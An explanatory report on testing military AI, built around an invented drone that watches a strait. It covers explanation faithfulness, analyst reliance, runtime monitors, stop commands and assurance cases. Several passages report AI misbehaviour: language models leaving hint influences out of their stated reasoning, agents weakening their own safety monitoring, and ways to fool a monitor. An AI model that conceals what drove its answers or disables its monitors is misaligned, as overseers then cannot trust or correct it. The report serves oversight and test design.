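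The filling that replaces the missing pixels can also change the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites experiments in which the ranking of six explanation methods varied with the filling. At sea, the detector might mistake a black patch for a dark hull, which would raise the score, while a patch of nearby water would lower it. The tester should choose the filling before the test, preferably use two different ones, and distrust any heat map that passes with only one.

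### Stability

An explanation should not change much when nothing important has changed. The drone films the same boat for many seconds, so the tester can compare neighbouring frames in which the detector gives nearly the same score. One way to do this is to take the top-ranked tenth of pixels in each frame's heat map, align the boat across the two frames, and calculate how much the highlighted areas overlap. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites research in which changes to an image too small for a person to notice altered the heat map. An analyst who saw the highlighted area jump from the bow to the stern between two identical-looking frames would have good reason to ignore the heat map.

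Stability is a weak test on its own. A program that always highlighted the middle of the boat would score perfectly but reveal nothing about the detector. An unstable heat map can also accurately reflect an unstable detector. The tester should therefore run the stability test on explanations that have already passed a deletion test, and use it mainly to decide whether they are steady enough for an analyst to use.

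### Whether people can predict the system

A person who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do. The tester could show analysts a boat the detector flagged, along with the heat map for that detection, and ask whether the detector would still flag the boat without its wake. The tester would then edit out the wake and run the detector to check their answers. Another group of analysts would answer the same question without the heat map. If both groups did equally well, the heat map would not have helped the analysts predict the detector's behavior.

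In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind on language models, using AI agents instead of human predictors. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A good explanation of the error should let a reader predict that drop.

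Each predicting agent was given a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had been useful in earlier tests on models trained to have a hidden behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. One tool's output stated that link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

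This result covers only language models and three particular tools, so it doesn't predict how well a heat map of a ship will work. The design is worth copying because the answers come from running the model on the edited inputs, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right.

### Whether people rely on it at the right times

An explanation should, above all, help an analyst on duty tell right flags from wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A test has to measure both, because an analyst who rejected every flag would show no over-reliance.

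In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 62.4 to 65.4 per cent because they followed a mostly correct adviser more often, not because they got better at spotting its mistakes.

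The same behaviour could do harm in the strait, where only about 9 per cent of flags were correct in the earlier example of rare targets. If analysts followed and overrode flags at the rates in the car experiment, they would judge 42.7 per cent of flags correctly without explanations and 41.0 per cent with them. This comparison is rough, because the drop in overrides may not be real and trained analysts may behave differently from car buyers. But an explanation that merely makes people more willing to agree with the system will help only if the system is usually right.

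Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that showed separate assessments from the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed correct advice more often (80.0 per cent, up from 70.8) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5). Agreement was no sign that the advice was correct, because the AI was right equally often when the assessments conflicted. Both assessments came from the same model. An analyst could make the same mistake by treating the detector's class label and its heat map as two pieces of evidence. A radar contact would be a much better second source.

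Other experiments found that explanations had a similar effect, but that results were better when people could check the evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from an AI. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

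*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that people tended to rate a chatbot's wrong claims about data as less accurate when each claim linked to the analysis behind it than when they saw the code or no explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that pointed to specific evidence in a quiz question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. The evidence therefore supports some explanations, those that direct people to something they can verify. Traceability may help the analyst as well as the investigator, since a link from the flag to the full-resolution image could be more useful than a paragraph about why the detector raised it.

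The command can measure this by having analysts judge each recording before they see the detector's flag and again afterwards. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people watching for cyberattacks on drones, used two measures suited to this design. The first is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their own judgment when they were right and the AI was wrong. A good explanation raises the first rate without lowering the second.

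Sample size will be a problem. Even with 240 people making 16 judgements each, the car-price experiment could reliably detect only differences in overall accuracy of 3.7 points or more. A navy may have only 20 trained analysts, so each would have to judge hundreds of flags, and even then the trial would detect only fairly large effects.

### When a model explains itself in words

Suppose the supplier adds a language model that writes a short assessment of each flagged vessel and shows its reasoning. That reasoning may justify the assessment without reflecting how the model reached it. One way to check is to add a detail to the input that changes the assessment, then see whether the reasoning mentions it.

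In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models mention hints that influence their answers, using multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a claim that an expert favoured a certain answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When training had led a model to exploit such hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

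Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged it in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of cases, nearly twice its earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, so the increase doesn't show that the model had become more open about using hints.

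The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that involved social pressure. They acknowledged a hint from unauthorised access to the answers 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for a hint from a Stanford professor and 35.5 per cent for a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer. This is a risk for a military staff, because if the input mentions that a senior officer suspects a certain vessel, the model might change its assessment to match and then cite the shape of the hull as the reason.

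The result also depends on the judging method. Young mainly used another language model as the judge. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. If a contract required 80 per cent, three of the 12 models would pass under the first method and seven under the second, but one of those three would fail under the second. The contract therefore has to specify the judging method as well as the threshold. The buyer also has to test the model it means to buy, because most of the models in the study have newer successors.

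A reader can't easily tell which steps in a model's stated reasoning affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from different points in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model checked for mistakes looked almost alike, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models, given only the text, were better than a simple baseline at picking out the important steps, but did much worse than was possible. Du and colleagues did not test people, who might do better or worse than the models.

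*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to the hint tests, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account that leaves out one influence may still describe the others truthfully. Young also cites an argument that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even if it is an imperfect account. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) includes completeness among its conditions for a faithful explanation, so an account that left out the senior officer's suspicion would fail.

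The disagreement is largely about which standard to apply, and the purpose of the requirement can settle that. An inquiry needs a complete account, while an analyst may only need to know that the stated reasons had some effect on the answer. A tester can check for this effect by altering a reason and seeing whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this property necessity.

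### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

Suppose the detector has learned to recognise boats by their wakes, because almost every boat in the training images was moving. The supplier's heat map always highlights the hull. In a survey, analysts would say the explanations make sense, because a person would look for the hull. In a faithfulness test, the tester replaces the hull with water, and the detector still flags the wake. When the tester removes the wake and leaves the hull, the flag disappears.

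The survey measured whether the explanation matched the analysts' idea of a good reason, while the faithfulness test measured whether it matched how the detector worked. The difference would matter the first time smugglers cut their engines and drifted across at dawn. Analysts who had seen hundreds of highlighted hulls would have no reason to expect the detector to miss a boat without a wake. A faithful heat map would have given the command that warning by highlighting the wakes, but it might well have scored worse in the survey.

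High trust ratings are fairly easy to get. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), clinicians rated their trust in three ways of finding brief disturbances in sleep recordings: 7.3 for an AI without explanations, 8.4 for their own manual work, and 8.8 for an AI with explanations. The highest rating could be justified if the AI was good, but one participant performed poorly and showed strong signs of misplaced trust. Trust ratings can show whether analysts are likely to use a display, but they are not evidence that its explanations are true or that the analysts' decisions are better.

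A requirement for explanations therefore needs a test on the detector as well as one with people:

> If the system shows an explanation with its flags, the tester shall draw 200 flags at random and, for each, replace the 10 per cent of the vessel's pixels that the explanation ranks highest with nearby water. In at least 180 cases, the score shall fall further than when the tester replaces the same number of the vessel's pixels chosen at random. In a separate trial, 20 trained analysts shall each judge 200 flags, 100 with the explanation and 100 without it. With the explanation, they shall reject at least 80 per cent of wrong flags and accept at least 95 per cent of correct ones, and neither figure shall be lower than without it. If the explanation fails either test, the supplier shall remove it from the analyst's screen. The head of operations is accountable for the result.

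A heat map that ranked pixels at random would succeed in about 100 of the 200 cases, so 180 is well beyond luck.

### Documentation and tested performance as an alternative

If the supplier removes a failed explanation, the analyst still needs some basis for deciding which flags to believe. Some critics would say that the command should have started with that problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) rejects the field's assumption that explanations give users the right amount of trust, because people tend to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Commanders already rely on radar and medicines without understanding in detail how they work. Good test results, honest documentation and someone accountable for both may help the analyst more than a heat map would.

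Experiments give this view some support. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people need information about the reliability of advice to override it at the right times. They cite earlier studies in which it helped to show people how likely the AI was to be right. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites similar findings from medicine, including labels that gave clinicians facts about a model's calibration. In the strait, the system could show a line beside each flag, such as "In haze, at this score, 31 of the last 100 flags were correct." The analyst can act on that quickly, and a tester can check it against the records.

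But such figures describe groups of flags, so an analyst can't use them to learn why this trawler looked military. They also apply only to conditions that someone has tested. The detector that relied on wakes could get excellent results for a year if almost every boat in the tests was moving, and a faithful heat map might reveal the weakness before any smuggler found it. Explanations are therefore probably more valuable to the engineers and testers, who have time to check them, than to an analyst with ten seconds per flag. However, most of the experiments on reliance involved civilians doing short, low-stakes tasks, so trained military analysts could behave differently.

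NATO's wording leaves room for either approach, since the principle includes review procedures as a means to understanding and doesn't mention an explanation for each output. A command could argue that published test results, a traceable record and a trained analyst satisfy the principle. That argument would be fairly strong for a camera whose flags an analyst can check by zooming in. It would be much weaker for a system that ranked vessels by suspected intent, because nothing the analyst could look at would show that the ranking was wrong.

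## Testing governability

NATO's governability principle covers four abilities that a tester can examine separately: staying within the intended function, noticing unintended behaviour, letting a person intervene, and stopping safely. In the summary of its Autonomy Implementation Plan, NATO says it will use the Review Board to apply the principles to autonomous systems and wants Allies to "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". It sets no measures for this, so the figures in the table are invented for the surveillance system.

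| Ability | Measure | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within the intended function | Actions outside the permitted set | At most one per 100 flight hours |
| Noticing unintended behaviour | Share of out-of-range episodes that raise an alarm, and rate of false alarms | At least 90 per cent, with at most one false alarm per ten flight hours |
| Letting a person intervene | Share of alarms that analysts handle correctly and in time, during normal work | At least 80 per cent within 60 seconds |
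| Stopping safely | Share of stops that work, and time taken, with and without the radio link | At least 98.5 per cent, within two seconds of a command |

### What ISO/IEC means by control

The closest civil standard is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It defines controllability as the property that lets a controller (an authorised person or another external agent) intervene in how an AI system functions. The system must show the controller its state, and it must accept and execute instructions that change that state. A drone that obeys every stop command would still fail the first requirement if the analyst's screen showed it on its planned route during a detour.

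The specification advises designers to define states that last long enough to test, that qualified people can observe, and that defined operations can bring about. The surveillance drone could have five states: on route, on a detour, returning to route, link lost, and flying to the recovery point. The tester can then give the stop command in each state and check where the drone ends up. A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so if nobody can establish the drone's state, that state is unsafe even if the drone is flying normally.

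The term "disengagement" could cause trouble in a contract because NATO and ISO/IEC use it differently. In NATO's principle, it is a step that people take when a system misbehaves. In the ISO/IEC specification, disengagement of control means that a controller releases the points through which it was controlling the system. For example, an analyst who presses stop to disengage a system in NATO's sense is engaging control under the ISO/IEC definition.

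ISO/IEC also covers levels of controllability and ways to verify and validate it, with sample reports. But it says only that a transfer of control should ideally happen within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity, so the project still has to set the time limit in seconds.

### Staying within the intended function

The tester needs a written list of what the system may do without human approval. The surveillance drone may turn its camera and fly up to three kilometres off its route. The list might also require it to stay between 250 and 350 metres above the water and limit each detour to five minutes. A script can then compare every flight log with the list and count the violations. If there are no violations in 300 flight hours, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most one per 100 hours.

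Ordinary patrols rarely bring a drone close to its limits, so the tester should also try to provoke violations. For example, the tester could feed the software low-scoring marks just beyond the three-kilometre limit and see whether the drone pursues them.

NATO's wording covers both how a system behaves and how people use it. If an analyst points the drone's camera at a beach to watch bathers, the analyst is misusing the drone even though it performs only permitted actions. Detecting this requires a reviewer who knows the patrol's purpose to check a sample of the analysts' commands.

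A low violation rate can also hide bad behaviour. A drone that spends its morning following wave crests may stay within its limits, never flying more than three kilometres from its route or taking longer than five minutes over a detour, even though the patrol is useless.

### How a runtime monitor works

A **runtime monitor** is a separate check that watches a system in use and raises an alarm, or stops the system, when it leaves its operating conditions. The simplest kind compares measurements with fixed limits. If the operating conditions require visibility of at least five kilometres and a sensor on the drone measures four, the monitor raises an alarm.

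Some changes have no sensor of their own, such as spray on the lens or floating ice. A statistical monitor looks for images that differ from those the detector trained on. It typically works like this:

1. The detector turns each training image into a list of numbers that summarise its content, and the monitor stores these lists.
2. During a flight, the monitor calculates how far the list for each new image is from the nearest stored ones.
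3. If the distance exceeds a cut-off, the monitor marks the image as unfamiliar.
4. If enough recent images are unfamiliar, perhaps eight of the last ten, it raises an alarm.

Lowering the cut-off catches more unfamiliar images but raises more false alarms. Waiting for eight images out of ten to be flagged removes many false alarms but delays real ones by about eight seconds if the system checks one image a second. The tester should measure the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the delay together, with the settings the system will use in service.

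As with rare vessels, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose ten out-of-range episodes occur in 100 flight hours and the monitor catches nine. With one false alarm an hour, only nine of its 109 alarms would be real, and analysts would soon learn to dismiss them. Under the limit of one false alarm per ten hours, nine of 19 would be real.

### What a monitor can miss

A statistical monitor measures how unfamiliar an input is, so it can miss errors the detector makes on familiar-looking images. The detector that learned to recognise boats by their wakes would miss a drifting boat on a calm, clear morning, but the monitor would probably raise no alarm because the picture would look like thousands of training images. A frozen camera would cause the same problem, since each copy of the last good image looks familiar. A simple rule that raises an alarm when the picture stops changing would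 catch the frozen camera, but only if someone anticipates that failure.

The monitor can also share the detector's weaknesses. If the monitor uses the detector's summary of each image, both will miss anything the summary leaves out. An opponent who knows how the monitor works may be able to paint a hull so that it fools the detector without looking unusual to the monitor.

Testers need to report the monitor's results separately for each condition, as they do for the detector. A monitor that caught every case of thick fog and no cases of ice would still score 90 per cent on a test set that was nine-tenths fog. They also need to report results separately for cases near the boundary, because visibility of 4.9 kilometres looks almost the same as 5.1.

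### Testing the people and the machine together

The monitor's alarm is useful only if the analyst acts on it. David Helmer of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory says in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* that many systems rely on a human to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check effectively whether the human will do so. They also often overlook cases where a person overrules a machine that was right. In the session's audience, more people rejected than accepted the idea that human-centred testing of military AI includes measuring human performance with AI-enabled systems.

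The session's summary warns that a system with 95 per cent reliable AI can do worse than one with 90 per cent if people struggle to make up for its gaps. Suppose 1,000 vessels pass. One detector misses 50, and the analyst finds only five of those because the screen is cluttered, so 45 go undetected. A second detector misses 100 but makes its uncertain cases easy to check, so the analyst finds 60 of them and 40 go undetected. A buyer who tested only the detectors would choose the first, even though more vessels go undetected when analysts use it.

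Human trials are hard to scale. According to the summary, most systems can be tested with tens of participants at best, while AI often needs a very large number of test cases. Helmer adds that nobody yet has a validated way to simulate the human participants, so a command can't enlarge its sample by simulating its analysts.

Experiments on supervising ships suggest what the trial should vary. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated ships. Each person dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them, and then a takeover, in which they had to notice the event themselves. Performance was worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds to act rather than 60, and without a decision aid. Monitoring for 30 minutes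 instead of five affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, though an analyst's shift lasts much longer.

The surveillance trial should include both kinds of event, because a test with alarms alone would not show whether analysts notice what the monitor misses. It should also include difficult traffic. Brandsæter and Madsen ran 56 simulator experiments with seven navigators, using eight scenarios based on real traffic at a Norwegian ferry crossing. The navigators supervised the autonomous ship well in simple traffic, but in more complex scenarios they were worse at intervening when, and only when, it was necessary. Results also varied a lot between navigators, so an average over 20 analysts could hide a few who rarely intervene correctly.

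Workload can change suddenly, for example when a fishing fleet leaves harbour at dawn. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) tests small changes in the number of drones separately from large jumps, to look for a shock effect. A trial in the strait could do the same with vessels. To measure timing, the trial could follow *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), which records when each trial starts, when the alert sounds and when the participant presses a button. It then asks participants how many hazards there were, where they were and in what order they came, to separate people who understood the situation from those who merely reacted. These participants had no time limit, but the analyst would need one.

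### A trial of people overseeing an AI agent

A recent experiment shows why testers should not ask operators how well they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

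Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The amount of activity was also a poor guide to success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but they spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved a defect. They may have been reading or thinking. A command that judged its analysts' vigilance by their clicks could therefore reward the wrong people. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably separate success from failure either.

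The order of the tasks may matter most for designing a trial. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and resolution rates before and after a visible failure were nearly equal overall, so the evidence is only suggestive. But if alertness fades this fast, a trial that gives analysts ten alarms in an afternoon will greatly overstate how well they perform on an ordinary patrol.

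The 39 per cent figure doesn't carry over to the strait, because code review has no ten-second deadline and these participants weren't military analysts. A tester can still use the same design there, planting faults whose correct answer is known, mixing them with correct behaviour, and scoring what people do.

### Stopping with and without a link

The stop test should measure how long the drone takes to stop acting on the detector's flags, and whether it returns to its route at the right height and stays there. A drone that obeyed the command but resumed its detour a minute later would pass a test that ended too soon. The tester should give the command at awkward moments, such as during a sharp turn or while the software is restarting. The slowest stopping times matter more than the average.

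When the radio link fails, the stop command can't reach the drone. ISO/IEC calls this an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which a system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, and lists communication interruption among the causes. The drone therefore needs a response it can carry out alone. For the surveillance system, that response is to end any detour and fly to its recovery point. The tester should report trials with a failed link separately from those with a working one.

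This response would let smugglers with a radio jammer send the drone home whenever they wanted to cross. The command could instead let the drone finish its planned route without a link. That would make jamming less useful, but the drone would fly for longer with nobody able to stop it. The contract should record which risk the command accepted.

### The whole chain and the time it takes

Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of out-of-range inputs, the analyst responds correctly to 80 per cent of its alarms, and the stop command works 99 per cent of the time. The system then stops as it should in about 71 per cent of cases (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.713). Out of 1,000 out-of-range inputs, the monitor misses 100, the analyst mishandles 180, and the command fails in about seven cases.

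A supplier could truthfully advertise the 99 per cent. Making the stop command perfect would raise the overall figure only to 72 per cent, whereas raising the analysts' rate to 95 per cent would bring it to 85. (A stop command that works 99 per cent of the time would also probably fail the earlier requirement of 200 trials without a failure, which it has a 13 per cent chance of passing.)

The multiplication is valid only if the tester measures each rate in cases where the earlier steps worked. If haze both triggers the alarm and makes the analyst's picture harder to judge, an 80 per cent rate measured in clear weather is too high. Analysts may also notice some problems without an alarm. If they caught a fifth of the episodes that the monitor missed, the total would rise to about 73 per cent.

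A correct stop can still come too late. Suppose the planned route passes three kilometres from an airport's approach path, and the drone turns towards the path to follow a line of wave crests. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would reach the path in 108 seconds. The table compares an invented time budget with that limit. It gives a typical time for each step and a slow time that the step exceeds in only one of 20 cases.

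| Step | Typical time (seconds) | Slow time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises the alarm | 10 | 20 |
| Alarm reaches the screen | 1 | 3 |
| Analyst understands it and gives the stop command | 30 | 75 |
| Drone stops acting on the flags | 1 | 2 |
| Drone turns away | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 52 | 115 |

The typical case finishes with 56 seconds to spare, but the slow case finishes seven seconds too late. Adding up the slow times is pessimistic, because the steps will rarely all be slow at once unless they share a cause. The tester should time the whole chain as well as each step.

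The analyst's time is the largest and least certain item. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 47 ship's captains estimated that in an emergency they need about three minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and some said up to ten. These estimates include walking time and are recollections rather than measurements. The paper also cites estimates of around 20 seconds or more for people already in a control room. An allowance of 30 seconds is therefore plausible for an analyst at a desk but leaves little margin, particularly if the analyst is also watching other vessels.

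Better alarms could save time. In the captains' most stressful emergencies, the officer on watch handed over effectively in 27 of 37 cases, while messages and alarms from the bridge equipment were effective in only 18 and ineffective in 11. A remote analyst has no colleague on board to explain what is happening, so the alarm should show what changed and what the drone is doing now.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes another approach, in which an autonomous ship responds to an alert with one cautious manoeuvre while it waits for a person, who can override the manoeuvre at once. Similarly, the drone could circle where it is as soon as the monitor raises an alarm. If circling works as reliably as the stop command, the drone would make itself safe in 0.90 × 0.99, or 89 per cent, of episodes before anyone responded. Every false alarm would interrupt the patrol, which would matter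 little for this drone but might be dangerous for a system protecting a convoy.

With these points in mind, the command could add a requirement for the whole chain:

> Over six months of ordinary shifts, the tester shall stage 200 out-of-range episodes by inserting recorded fog, glare or spray into the video feed without warning the analysts. In at least 170 of them, the drone shall stop acting on the detector's flags within 90 seconds. The tester shall also review 200 justified detours, of which the analysts may have stopped no more than ten. If the system fails, the drone shall fly without detours until the system passes a new trial. The head of operations is accountable for the result.

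With 20 analysts, each would face one staged episode every two or three weeks, which is rare enough to keep the trial realistic. A pass mark of 170 supports a claim that a system works 80 per cent of the time, and the system that works 71 per cent of the time would almost certainly fail.

### When the component is an agent built on a language model

Suppose the command replaces the detour rule with an agent, a program in which a language model chooses its own next steps and carries them out with software tools. The agent plans the patrol, looks up vessels in databases and sends reports to other headquarters.

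The set of permitted actions must now cover messages, files and database queries as well as flight. A list of permitted tools is easy to enforce but too coarse, since an agent allowed to send reports can send a false one. The tester should count the forbidden actions that other software blocked as well as those that succeeded, because many blocked attempts would mean that safety depends heavily on that software. The tester also has to repeat each scenario many times, since the same agent may act differently on the same input.

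Monitoring single actions is no longer enough, because each step can look reasonable while the sequence does harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes "contamination", in which an agent saves something wrong and later relies on it. If the agent wrongly records a ferry as suspicious on Monday, its plans for the rest of the week may build on that entry. The tester could plant such an error, measure how long it takes anyone to detect it, and check whether the agent retracts everything it based on the error.

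Stopping is also harder to define for an agent than for a drone. A drone has stopped its detour once it returns to its route, but halting an agent doesn't recall a report that another navy has already read. The stop test should check that no scheduled task or second agent is still running, and list any effects that remain.

People's attention may be the first limit on human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Over 1,000 reports, that difference is 96 extra reviews, or eight hours' work at five minutes each. A buyer should therefore ask how much review an agent needs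 to reach the required reliability, as well as how accurate it is without review.

An agent with access to computer systems may also be able to affect the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two recent incidents in which AI agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The command should keep the monitor, logs and stop command on systems that the agent has no permission to change, and have the tester confirm that these restrictions hold.

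### Whether a stop button helps if nobody knows when to press it

A project may rely too heavily on a bench test of the stop command because it is the easiest governability test to run. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue more broadly, in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, that human oversight of AI in military targeting nominally meets the requirement to keep a person in the loop, but that automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine), incentives and the opacity of the systems undermine it. On this view, even a stop command that works 99 per cent of the time may mainly shift blame to the person who didn't use it.

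The button is still necessary, but it proves little on its own. ISO/IEC calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight, and even an alert analyst can do nothing with a switch that doesn't work.

Staged episodes are better because they test whether people recognise when to act, but they cover only the faults that the tester thought of. If the detector misses boats without wakes, even a well-trained analyst sees an empty sea and has no reason to intervene. Only a comparison with an independent record, such as a patrol boat's, would reveal that fault.

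People can also exercise control well before an emergency. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, an overview of research sponsored by the British Ministry of Defence, considers human involvement beyond the operator at the controls and notes that its nature and the reasons for it vary with the type of system and its use. In the strait, people choose the operating conditions, cap the length of detours and decide which alarms should stop the drone automatically. A weekly review might find that 40 of the last 50 detours ended at a wave crest, even though none had looked odd enough to stop at the time.

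These replies largely answer the objection for the surveillance drone, because its mistakes are mostly visible and slow to cause harm. They work less well for a system that recommends targets, because the person may have only seconds to decide and no independent way to check the recommendation.

Incentives are the hardest part to test. An analyst has to explain stopping a good patrol but may never hear about letting a bad one continue. The command could set an acceptable number of needless stops per month and require explanations only above that number. It could also compare analysts' response rates to staged and real alarms, since a large gap would suggest that they know what to do but have reasons not to do it.

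## Assembling the evidence and deciding whether to certify

Once testing ends, the command has a detection rate, an audit of flags, timings for the stop command and supplier records. An approving officer cannot tell from any of these whether to let the surveillance drone fly. An **assurance case** combines them into a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a given use, with evidence for each step. Industries where failures can kill have used such cases for over fifty years, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

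### A fragment for the surveillance system

The top claim has to name the version, the use and an end date:

> Version 3 of the detector, on the current drone and camera, is acceptable for unarmed surveillance of the strait, within the stated operating conditions, until 31 December 2027.

The command could support it with three narrower claims. The results in the table are invented, like the system.

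| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds vessels reliably | It marked 1,931 of 2,000 recorded passages | A detection rate of at least 95.8 per cent in ordinary traffic |
| An investigator can reconstruct past flags | An outsider rebuilt all 60 flags in the audit | At most 4.9 per cent of flags are impossible to rebuild |
| People and software stop the drone in time | The stop command worked in 200 of 200 trials, and the drone stopped in time in 174 of 200 staged episodes | The command fails at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the whole chain works at least 82 per cent of the time |

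Test results support these claims directly. Records show that the version in service is the one the tester examined. A process audit mostly helps the officer judge how far to trust the other evidence. For example, the 1,931 marks are good evidence if an auditor confirms that the developer never had access to the 2,000 recordings, but very weak evidence if the developer could open the folder.

The weakest evidence is in the row that looks strongest. Only 14 of the 2,000 passages show a boat drifting without a wake, and the detector found 12 of them. That supports a detection rate of only about 61 per cent for such boats, and smugglers can drift on purpose by turning off their engines. The officer could pay a crew to drift across 59 times, which would support a rate of 95 per cent if the detector found the boat every time. Or the officer could approve the drone for ordinary traffic only and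 keep a patrol boat at sea for the rest. A perfect stop command doesn't compensate for the weak detection evidence, because the top claim holds only if all three of the others do.

The case also has to stay current. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, divides the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. Maintenance is easy to neglect once the drone is in service.

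### AMLAS, a method for the learned component

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method from the University of York for building the part of the case that covers a learned component. It has six stages, which run alongside development:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the learned component.
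2. Translate them into requirements that a model can meet and a tester can check.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the choices made.
5. Have people independent of the developers verify it on data that played no part in training.
6. Install it, test it in realistic scenarios, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold.

At each stage, the team fills in a template argument, drawn as a diagram that links claims to evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking system and reports 34 pieces of safety evidence.

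Much of the difficulty lies in the second stage's translation. For a car, Hawkins and colleagues turn "identify pedestrians" into a requirement that the box the software draws around each person be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that would fit. The last stage can then allow for a model that falls short on single images. In another of their examples, a detector is right in 80 per cent of frames, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If errors were independent, the majority result from five frames would be right 94 per cent of the time. But errors tend to occur together in neighbouring frames, so a team would have to measure the actual improvement.

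AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave its defence to the wider safety case. The AMLAS argument for a drone could therefore be flawless even if the system requirements specified the wrong size of boat to look for.

AMLAS also covers only part of what NATO's principles require. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS safety requirements always concern performance and robustness, so traceability and most of governability need separate arguments. AMLAS was designed mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples, although *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and error. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for not fully covering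 systems that keep learning in service, and for a shortage of software tools. The first criticism matters little for a vessel detector whose weights stay fixed between updates.

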